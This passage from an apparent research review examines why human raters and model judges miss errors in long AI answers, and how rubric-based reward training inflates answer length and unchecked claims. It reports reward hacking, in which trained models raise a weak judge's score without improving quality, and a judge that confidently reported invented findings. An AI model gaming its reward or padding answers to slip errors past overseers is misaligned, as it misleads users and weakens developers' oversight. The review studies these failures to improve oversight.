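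Fewer comments do not prove that reviewers missed more bugs. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one, often a sign that something went wrong, fell slightly. When the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have approved AI-written code without checking it. The researchers conclude that quality did not collapse, but they cannot rule out problems that take longer to appear.

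Data from public projects also suggest that people are giving each line of code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 open-source repositories from AI developers and found that human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen since early 2024. The rate also fell for changes with no detectable AI involvement, though some of these may have contained undetected AI-written code. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most AI-generated changes in their data received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing when there was any.

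These studies show that k is shrinking relative to n in a profession that takes checking seriously, but they don't measure how many more errors get through, because none of them planted bugs and counted how many of them people caught.

### Help from other models

If people can't check everything, a language model could direct them to the parts most likely to be wrong. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, a tool that picks out the few parts of an AI-written code change that most need human attention and gives a reason for each.

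In the simple model, such a tool replaces k/n, the chance that a rater reaches the false claim at random, with the chance that the tool highlights it. A rater who can examine 10 of 40 claims has a 25% chance at random, so a tool that highlights 10 claims is useful if they include the false one more than 25% of the time. The test of Spotlight compared its output with existing review comments, so it did not measure whether people who use the tool catch more bugs.

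In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to decide, with no time limit, whether difficult factual claims were true. Some workers saw only the claim, while others also saw either ten Wikipedia passages or a short explanation that ChatGPT had based on those passages.

| Help provided | Average time per claim | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
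|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 2.53 minutes | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 1.01 minutes | 74% | 87% | 35% |

ChatGPT's explanations saved people a minute and a half per claim without lowering overall accuracy, but when ChatGPT was wrong, people did worse than with no help at all. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that they did not notice a problem. Many said they knew nothing about the topic and trusted the explanation.

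The ten passages for each claim averaged 188 words each, so reading all 1,880 words at 240 words a minute would take almost eight minutes. The workers had no deadline but spent only about two and a half minutes per claim, so they must have skimmed or skipped much of the text. Many real raters may do the same when they choose how long to spend.

Si and colleagues also showed people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. This made them less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but overall they were no more accurate than with the passages.

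Unlike an explanation of why a claim is true or false, a critique lists possible errors for the rater to check. Wen and colleagues mention that critiques, automatically generated tests and debates between models might help raters. They note that most studies of these methods have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, where people need help most.

Critiques also take time to check. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), language models reviewed programs and accepted only about 1% of the buggy ones. But they rejected 14% of the correct programs when they explained their verdicts, and 16% when they also proposed a fix. If 10 of 100 programs were buggy, models giving explanations and fixes would flag nearly all 10, plus about 14 correct ones. A person would then have about 24 programs to check instead of 100, but more than half of the warnings would be false.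 Whether this saves time depends on how quickly people can dismiss a false alarm, which the study did not measure.

Some false criticisms take a long time to dismiss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of scientific papers. The reviews repeatedly complained that a paper left out information it did contain, sometimes in a different section or in the supplementary material. To dismiss such a complaint, a reader has to find the information, which may mean searching most of the paper. A reader can quickly check a criticism that cites a particular line, so the form of a critique may matter as much as its accuracy.

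### Would more time help?

In several studies, people who spent more time were hardly more accurate, so running out of time may not be why raters miss errors, and a longer deadline may not help.

The largest study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants judged whether each figure was correct. The time they spent on the task had almost no correlation with their accuracy (below 0.04). They took an average of 55 seconds per table whether their judgment was right or wrong.

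Fregnan and colleagues found no link between the length of a code review and the chance of finding either of the two bugs. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people given Wikipedia passages took two and a half times as long as those given ChatGPT's explanations and were no more accurate overall.

These results are weaker evidence against the value of time than they seem, because people chose how long to spend. Someone who finds a table confusing will take longer over it and may still get it wrong, which can hide the benefit of extra time. When Beck and colleagues adjusted for the experimental conditions and for participants' age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, participants who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors. These participants also rejected more correct figures, so they may have caught more errors partly because they were more suspicious in general.

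Time could also have had little effect in this task, because each table had only one figure (n = 1) and everyone could examine it. Success depended on d, which varied greatly with the kind of error. People caught 82% of the errors that involved a misspelled or invented number, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions, and more time with the table is unlikely to help someone who doesn't understand those rules.

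The simple model explains why time can matter in one task and not in another. Extra time raises k, but it stops helping once the rater has examined every claim. Suppose a rater can examine 10 of the 40 claims in an answer. If d is 0.82, doubling k to 20 raises the chance of catching the error from about 21% to 41%. If d is 0.31, the chance rises from about 8% to 16%, and more time cannot raise it above 31%. To exceed that limit, the rater needs more knowledge or a source to check against.

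Direct evidence on deadlines is scarce. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, who found that people rely more on an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. This supports the idea that time pressure makes raters less critical, but it does not show that the effect is greater for long answers. To test that, researchers would have to plant the same error in short and long versions of an answer and randomly assign raters different deadlines. None of the studies described here did this.

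Raters may also not try harder when given a longer deadline. When Beck and colleagues required participants to enter the correct value for each figure they rejected, participants rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. A rater who must justify every rejection in writing has a similar reason to let a doubtful answer pass, even with time to spare.

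## Errors that model judges miss in long answers

The third premise of the argument is that model judges are not limited by time as people are. In the simple model of missed errors, a judge examines every claim (k = n) only if the whole text fits into its input and every part of the text affects the verdict. The judge also needs some way to tell whether a claim is true, which determines d, its chance of recognising an error.

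### Taking in the whole text

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had seven models judge outputs that averaged about 9,250 tokens. Some inputs exceeded the judge's window, especially when they also included a rubric and a reference answer, and in those cases the judge returned no verdict.

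A judge can fail while still returning a verdict, which is harder for a developer to notice than a missing one. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro searched 60 documents for 180 planted errors. It found 50% of them when it received one document at a time, 60% in small batches and only 2.8% in large batches. It still reported findings confidently, including a "quantum-powered toaster" that appeared in none of the documents. A large batch of documents is a harsher test than one long answer, but the result shows that a fluent verdict does not prove the judge used the whole text.

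### Where the error is

In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how answer length and error position affect a judge. Gemini 2.5 wrote answers to 100 questions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (roughly 750 to 6,000 words). The researchers made two copies of each answer, then inserted a false fact or a harmful phrase into one and a similar but true or harmless passage at the same place in the other. A good judge should prefer the second copy, and it could not choose by length or style because the copies were otherwise identical.

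The test had 7,200 pairs, which matches a design with one planted error per pair. An answer of n thousand tokens would have n possible positions for the error, giving 36 combinations of length and position for each of the two kinds of error on each of the 100 questions. In the longest answers, the judge then had to notice one bad passage in about 6,000 words, which would take a person 25 minutes to read.

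The researchers compared GPT-4o, working as an LLM judge, with a Skywork reward model.

| | GPT-4o | Skywork reward model |
|---|---|---|
| As answers got longer | Accuracy was relatively high at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, then generally fell | Accuracy changed much less |
| By position of the error | Lowest in the middle, higher at the beginning and end | Highest towards the end |

GPT-4o's decline is more likely to come from giving too little weight to the middle of a long text than from a lack of knowledge. It did better on the same kinds of error in shorter answers, and it had written the false facts itself. The researchers suggest that the reward model learned in training to concentrate on the later part of its input, because the two texts in a training pair begin with the same question and differ only afterwards.

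Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long answers better. Training also seems to correct part of the weakness. When the researchers trained judges on answers of different lengths, LLM judges tended to do better after training on longer ones, while reward models did about equally well whatever the length of the training answers.

The main part of *Long-form RewardBench* used ordinary answers without planted errors, and its results show less clearly that length makes judges less accurate. GPT-4o picked the best answer 60.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% on RewardBench 2, whose answers average about 310 tokens. But GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher on the long answers, at 74.6% against 72.3%. These comparisons are rough because the questions differ. Chen and colleagues also object that language models chose most of the "best" answers in *Long-form RewardBench*, so a judge may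 score well by sharing their biases. The test with planted errors avoids this problem because the researchers knew which copy was worse.

### Longer is not always worse

Chen and colleagues used verdicts from human experts instead. They divided each of six datasets into quarters by length and measured how often four strong judges agreed with the experts in each quarter.

| Material | Average length in tokens | Accuracy from shortest to longest |
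|---|---|---|
| Research reports with their original layout | 10,131 | Generally fell |
| Scientific surveys | 28,758 | Generally fell |
| Long reasoning that ends in an answer | 3,053 | Generally fell |
| Research reports as plain text | 18,013 | Higher in the second quarter than in the first or last |
| Creative writing | 3,509 | Did not fall, and rose for some judges |
| Medical systematic reviews | 4,764 | No clear pattern |

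Accuracy fell on the dataset with the shortest outputs but did not fall steadily on plain-text reports six times as long, so word count alone cannot explain the pattern. Even where accuracy fell, length may not have been the cause. For example, harder mathematics problems usually need longer solutions, and their answers are also harder to judge.

On the reasoning dataset, where the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, providing a reference answer raised average accuracy across all the judges from 55% to 82%.

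Model judges can also give a long answer a high score for content that doesn't answer the question. One user asked how to set the direction of an electric field in a chemistry simulation when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. Only a few sentences of the reply, which was about 12,000 tokens long, addressed that problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. In another case, the same judge confused two Anthropic streaming features with similar names and gave 8.85 to a 14,000-token answer about the wrong one, while the human score was 5.37.

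If model judges miss errors because they struggle to give weight to each part of a long text, checking claims one at a time should help. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that a judge checking individual facts was 92% accurate on short answers and 94% on long ones. The test covered only 500 facts, but it showed no sign that length reduces the judge's accuracy once an answer is split into claims.

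Models can't be given more time as human raters can, but the nearest equivalent, longer reasoning before the verdict, has had mixed effects. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, it lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 58% to 53%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 with extra reasoning and 66 without, while GPT-5.4 caught 56 with it and 60 without, though differences this small could be due to chance.

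### Errors that the answer alone cannot reveal

A judge may give full weight to every sentence of an answer and still be unable to find an error without seeing the sources. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give the cost. The researchers showed this reply alone to a judge three times, and each time it found no error. When they added the passages, the judge pointed to one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

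A repeat of the comparison used 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. It measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using a better model did not make up for the missing document, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. This is partly by definition, because the labels depend on what the document says. A judge without the document could do better on claims about well-known facts, which it may have learned in training.

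Model judges that look for errors without seeing the source also raise many false alarms. On a set of news summaries, one judge flagged 93% of the incorrect sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. When given the source article, it flagged 31% of the correct sentences, although it caught slightly fewer errors.

A judge can still miss errors when it is given the source, since it then has another text to search. On summaries of long documents, adding the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge could not use a source that long. In a separate test on shorter material, they gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim. These sentences made up 11% of the source, but the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the full source, with a few more false alarms.

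Models can miss errors in scientific papers when they lack the information needed to check them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. In the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 caught about 80% of the numerical errors but only about 20% of the citation errors, where the paper misreported another paper's findings. The researchers' own system, which retrieved and read the cited papers, caught 47% of the citation errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. In the machine-learning papers, several systems that were not required to retrieve the cited papers caught 58% to 60% of the citation errors, perhaps because the models already knew that literature better.

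### Facts that are missing

Omissions are also hard for model judges to catch, because they leave no false sentence to notice. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations. They took complete notes and removed, added or altered a fact, then measured how often a judge with the transcript scored the flawed note below the original. Guessing would give 50%. Eight versions of the judge reached 79% to 94% for additions and alterations, but only 50% to 63% for omissions.

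Asking the judge to look for missing information did not help much. The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript, then checked the note for each one. One version of this method still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, along with 6% of the complete ones. Litvak found the same weakness with much longer texts. Between them, all the systems he tested caught 93 of his 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

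### How human and model misses differ

No study seems to have tested hurried people and current model judges on the same long texts with the same planted errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an early comparison by Gertz and colleagues on 200 short radiology reports. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the planted errors, senior radiologists 89.3%, and less senior doctors 80.0%.

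*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison on long texts. Specialists with PhD-level knowledge checked claims in AI-written research reports on their own subjects. The claims included 143 with known answers, and the researchers had altered most of these 143 to make them false. A search agent built on GPT-4.1 checked the same claims.

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
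|---|---|---|---|
| Expert right | 64 | 23 | 87 |
| Expert wrong | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| Total | 104 | 39 | 143 |

The experts judged 61% of the 143 claims correctly and the agent 73%. Both were wrong on 16 claims, close to the 15 expected if their mistakes were unrelated (56 × 39 / 143). When the experts reviewed the agent's verdicts and evidence, they corrected their own verdicts on 32 of the 40 claims that only the agent had judged correctly. They switched to the wrong verdict on just four of the 23 that only they had judged correctly.

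These experts had no short deadline, and the researchers pointed out each claim to check. The experiment therefore compares how well people and a model can tell whether a claim is true, but not how well they would notice a false one in a long report. That comparison has to draw on separate studies with different texts and errors.

| Kind of error | Person short of time | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
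| Near the end of a long answer | Often misses it, as in code review | Skywork did best here, and GPT-4o did better here than in the middle |
| In the middle of a long answer | Depends on how far the person gets | The weakest position for GPT-4o |
| Contradicts a source | Misses it without time to consult the source | Misses it without access to the source |
| Leaves out an important fact | May miss it about as often as a false statement | Misses it much more often than a false statement |
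| Requires specialist knowledge | May miss it even with more time | Misses it unless it has learned the fact or can look it up |

The human detection rate for omissions comes from a study, cited by Fox and colleagues, of AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians in that study caught a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the factual errors.

Model judges are not limited by reading time, so they can catch a contradiction on the last page that a hurried person never reaches. But both could easily miss an invented detail in the middle of a long answer if they have no source to check it against. Model judges also tend to make more mistakes by accepting errors than by rejecting correct work, at least when the models are small. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best small judges were false acceptances.

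## How training on judges' scores produces longer answers with more unchecked claims

When a model judge misses a false claim, it scores that one answer too high. If the score is used in training, the mistake spreads to other answers, because the language model learns to write more of whatever scored well. The incentive to add claims is easy to see in training with rubrics, which developers increasingly use to reward answers to questions that have no single correct answer.

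### How the points add up

The language model writes several answers to each question, often 8 or 16, and training favours those with above-average rewards. With a rubric, the reward is the weight of the criteria the judge marks as met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

Most criteria reward including something, such as a list of three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and few penalise errors or irrelevant material. Adding a claim can therefore raise the reward and rarely lowers it.

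In an invented example, two answers respond to a question whose rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. In each answer, one claim in ten is false, and a rater has time to check five claims.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 5 | 20 |
| Criteria met | 5 | 9 |
| Reward | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected false claims | 0.5 | 2 |
| Expected false claims that the rater never checks | 0 | 1.5 |

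Training will favour answers like B. The rater can check every claim in A but leaves 15 of B's claims unchecked, and on average 1.5 of those are false.

B would still score higher if the rubric had an eleventh criterion, that the answer contains no false claims. If errors occur independently, A has a 59% chance of containing none (0.9⁵) and B a 12% chance (0.9²⁰). With equal weights, the expected rewards become 0.51 for A and 0.83 for B. For A to catch up, the new criterion would need 8.5 times the weight of each of the others, or 46% of the whole rubric, even if the judge recognised every false claim.

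*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the incentive in real rubrics before any training. The researchers took a small model's answers to 300 medical questions, edited each in several ways and had the training judge rescore it.

| Edit | Change in reward, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for | +22.7 |
| Name an item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
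| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

Rewording alone moved the reward by about a point, so the last two changes are too small to matter. An answer could lose its most important advice, add one item without discussing it, and receive a higher reward.

### Training with a weak judge and a strong one

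Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the effects of this incentive over full training runs. Reward hacking means raising the training score without improving the quality that the score is meant to measure. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores weren't used in training. Because the answers and rubrics were the same, any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's comes from how the judges applied the criteria.

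Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit, meaning those it marked as met now but had not at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

The rate runs from zero, when each new credit is accepted by at least one panel model, to one, when the whole panel rejects every new credit. The measure probably understates the problem, because a credit is cleared if even one model accepts it when the others reject it.

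| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, nearly two thirds of the judge's new credit went to criteria that the whole panel considered unmet, even though the judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria, a rate that looks adequate for grading. Training had shifted the answers toward cases where the judge made mistakes. The same happened with larger models: the rate rose by about 25 points for versions with twice as many parameters and for those with more than four times as many.

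The judge made three kinds of mistake. In 36% of 53,447 cases, it gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35%, it credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related concept, or a mere mention of the topic, in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. All three kinds favour an answer that touches on many points over one that establishes a few.

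The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off, so they did not reveal the problem. It also appeared on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They give the model the rubric and have it write answers, then measure the probability the same model assigns to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises while training is useful, because the model is learning to meet the rubric's requirements without being given them. In training with the weak judge, it stopped rising at about the time the panel's scores peaked. A developer could stop training at that point, before later steps add more text that raises only the weak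 judge's scores.

### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

A better judge removes only one source of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model's answers on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging overall quality without a rubric.

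They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On the judges' scale, a correctness score of 5 meant one or two incorrect claims, and a score of 3 meant three or four. If the judges followed this scale, the trained model's answers each contained roughly one more false claim.

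The instructions explain some of the reversal, because they told the judges without a rubric to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with a plainer prompt might have been more forgiving. But the developer of a medical model would presumably want those instructions followed, and the rubrics gave them little weight. When the researchers sorted 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain. Another 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content, including 3.6% for criteria that required the judge to check whether something was true. In the invented example, accuracy needed 46% of the weight.

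After training, the answers met more of the "contain this" criteria, which carried most of the weight. The share met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can supply those by adding a stock sentence.

After training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, or from about 350 words to 960 at six characters per word, including spaces. That raises the reading time from a minute and a half to four minutes, so a rater with three minutes could not finish the trained model's answer.

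The researchers compared answers to the same 200 questions at eight points in training to see what accompanied the growth. They compared answers within each question because hard questions produce both low rubric scores and many errors, which would hide the pattern in pooled data. Answers that met more of the "contain this" criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher or lower share of incorrect claims (−0.01). So the added errors seem to come from the added claims, at about the same error rate, as in the invented example. Meeting the criteria for avoiding errors was unrelated to the number of claims.

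These correlations come from a single training run and do not prove that the rubric's imbalance caused the errors. The researchers also describe the trained model's answers as "claim-denser", but they report claims per answer, so it is unknown whether the answers contained more claims per 100 words.

Training on the strong judge's scores did less harm than training on the weak judge's. Medical answers grew 4.1 times longer under the weak judge and 2.8 times longer under the strong one, and their overall quality fell by 2.26 and 0.95 points respectively. In science, quality fell by 1.65 points under the weak judge and 0.31 under the strong one.

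### Answers that run into the limit

Answers also get longer when the judge gives one overall rating instead of adding up points. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) had the judge read the whole rubric and rate the answer this way. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same medical rubrics with different judges, then tested it on 1,000 HealthBench questions, with answers limited to about 4,000 characters.

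| Judge used in training | Answers that reached the limit | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 4.2% | 0.266 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.3% | 0.310 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.9% | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.4% | 0.317 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 0.208 |

GPT-OSS-120B, the judge whose ratings led to the longest answers, is the strong judge from the previous experiment. It marked separate criteria accurately but still rewarded length when it gave a single rating. The model trained on its ratings scored 0.208, below the untrained model, mainly because nearly every answer was cut off at the length limit. The trained model scored 0.322 on a larger set of questions, with room for answers about eight times as long.

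Two changes to training kept answers short when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. A length penalty reduced the share of answers that reached the length limit from 42.9% to 0.2%, and the score was 0.314 instead of 0.296. LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, reduced the share to 1.4%, with a score of 0.295. Most of the extra length in these runs therefore did not improve the score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to long answers, because any text past the limit was cut off.

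### Shorter answers that were no more appropriate

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* contains the best evidence that shortening the answers does not undo the harm, as it should if length were the cause. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with the ordinary sum of criteria and measured two qualities. *Coverage* is the HealthBench score on detailed criteria written for each question, much like those used in training. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that practising physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the answers on both sets.

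Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in verbose text.

The researchers then halved the maximum answer length during training. Answers became 42% shorter, but their appropriateness barely changed. The researchers conclude that length is "the vehicle, not the cause", and blame the practice of adding up points. It lets easy points make up for a missed decision, so a reminder to drink water can recover part of the credit lost by failing to send someone to hospital.

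The table compares this run with others from the same study, each averaged over three repetitions except for the untrained model.

| Training | Average characters | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 11,700 | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 6,800 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, judged in groups | 10,400 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 10,700 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
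| Sum, strong penalty for drifting from the starting model | 4,100 | 28.4 | 49.3 |

Answers of 10,700 characters under one overall rating were more appropriate than answers of 6,800 characters under the sum, so something other than length must account for the difference.

However, the length test does not fully support the "vehicle" claim. The shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the test does not show what would have happened at the original length. When the penalty for drifting brought answers down to 4,100 characters, appropriateness returned to 49.3. The researchers reasonably discount this run because the model had largely stopped learning, with coverage rising by less than two points. Even so, in the averages for Qwen3-4B, every version trained on a rubric judge's scores that wrote more than 5,000 characters per answer scored below 45 for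 appropriateness. Very long answers may be harmful under any scoring rule, and the choice of rule may determine how harmful they are.

Mahmoud and colleagues proposed instead that rubrics omit important failings. The new study tested a similar idea by adding one criterion to every rubric, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. With the ordinary sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost the same gain as from judging the existing criteria in groups. Some improvement was to be expected because the added criterion resembles the physicians' criteria, but the result still suggests that both explanations are partly right.

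### Points for a group of criteria

The alternative that the researchers propose, called *ProRubric*, sorts a checklist into two to five groups that match the stages of a professional's work. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

group score = 1 if all its criteria are met, otherwise 0

reward = total weight of the groups with a score of 1 / total weight of all groups

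Suppose the ten criteria in the invented example form two groups of five, one for urgent decisions and one for background information. Answer A meets all the urgent criteria and no others, so it earns 0.5. Answer B meets nine of the ten but misses one urgent decision, so it earns nothing for the urgent group and 0.5 for background. Its 15 extra claims no longer bring a higher reward than A's.

One real rubric concerned a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups, on recognition of an emergency, possible causes, the expected examinations, and clear communication. A language model also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a *failure clause*, a condition under which the group earns no points. The emergency group, for instance, earns no points if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

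ProRubric raised Qwen3-4B's appropriateness score to 36.8, compared with 26.0 under the sum, and its coverage to 35.0. The larger Qwen3-8B scored 45.8 for appropriateness instead of 29.5. The reply about the baby's fever shrank to 5,277 characters and met both physician criteria. Despite these gains over ordinary rubric training, both models still scored lower on appropriateness than before any training (54.1 and 62.5). Answers still averaged 9,800 characters, because points from different groups still add up.

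ProRubric's advantage over simpler changes is smaller. One overall rating of the unchanged checklist did as well on medical questions (36.7). In science, where criteria tend to require a derivation rather than a mention, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points and the simpler changes at most 3.2. ProRubric does worse than the sum when the user wants everything listed, scoring 61.1 against 62.9 on a benchmark of research questions that rewards breadth.

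Requiring an answer to meet every criterion can make the reward too strict. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a larger Qwen model to answer questions about long documents. In one run, half the reward depended on meeting the entire rubric. Reinforcement learning with this reward left accuracy unchanged at 22.8%, while using the average over criteria raised it to 24.6%. They suggest that too few answers met every criterion for the model to learn much. ProRubric's researchers had the same problem when they merged all the groups into one. About two thirds of the time, every answer to a question then received the same reward, leaving no difference for the training algorithm to use.

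The effect of training with the sum also varies by domain. On a different set of criteria, which cover whether an answer is direct, suited to the user, free of repetition and open about uncertainty, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers do not know why writing scores rose.

### Making answers shorter

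A limit cuts an answer off, while a penalty lowers the reward for long answers before they reach the limit. The penalty's effect depends on the length at which it begins. The runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* already reduced the reward for answers over 4,096 tokens. But the average answer could almost quadruple in length, to 11,700 characters, without incurring that penalty, because 11,700 characters is only about 2,900 tokens.

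A length penalty can also cut useful text. Wu and colleagues found that ordinary rubric training lengthened the median answer from 1,492 tokens to 2,569. The model also failed criteria against inventing facts about 2% more often. They then penalised long reasoning, the text a model writes before its answer. Reasoning shrank by more than half and answers by a third, but accuracy fell from 24.6% to 20.9%, below its level before reinforcement learning. Readers don't have to check the reasoning, so penalising only the answer's length would better suit the problem in this report.

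*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) identifies another way length control can backfire. Training compares each answer with the average for its group, so a bonus for one answer changes the treatment of the rest. Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74, with an average of 0.77. The last is the shortest and gets a bonus of 0.06, which raises the average to 0.785. Training now discourages the answer that scored 0.78, although nothing about it has changed, and encourages the worst answer. One existing method reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of answers with graded scores, but for 0.3% with pass-or-fail scores, where differences in quality are larger.

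The method first decides which answers to encourage based on quality alone. Among answers of above-average quality, it then gives a bonus only to those shorter than that group's average. The bonus is larger when the good answers are close in quality, because choosing a shorter one then sacrifices little quality.

| Study | Control | Effect on length | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Penalty for length | Share at the limit fell from 42.9% to 0.2% | Rose from 0.296 to 0.314 |
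| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Half the length limit | 42% shorter | Coverage fell from 32.1 to 30.4, appropriateness about the same |
| Wu and colleagues | Penalty for long reasoning | Answers 32% shorter | Accuracy fell from 24.6% to 20.9% |
| Weng and colleagues | Bonus for short answers of above-average quality | 32% shorter | Kept 98–102% of the gain from training |

Two earlier methods that mixed length into the reward kept only 68% to 76% of the gain at similar lengths. The new method also worked when a rubric supplied the reward, shortening the text by 28% and keeping 99% of the gain. Weng and colleagues counted the length of the reasoning and the answer together, so it is unclear how much less a person would have to read.

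Much of the length that training adds therefore seems avoidable with little loss in score. Whether shorter answers are easier to check depends on what the model leaves out. Dropping repetition gives a rater more time for each claim, but dropping explanations while keeping every claim makes the text denser, so the rater spends some of the saved time working out what the claims mean. None of the four studies in the table counted claims before and after shortening.

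### Who measured the harm

Nearly all of these results depend on other models' verdicts. Checks against experts suggest that these verdicts are reasonable for single criteria. In Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, the panel models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with one another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 for agreement with physicians, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, but it fell further behind on the criteria for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

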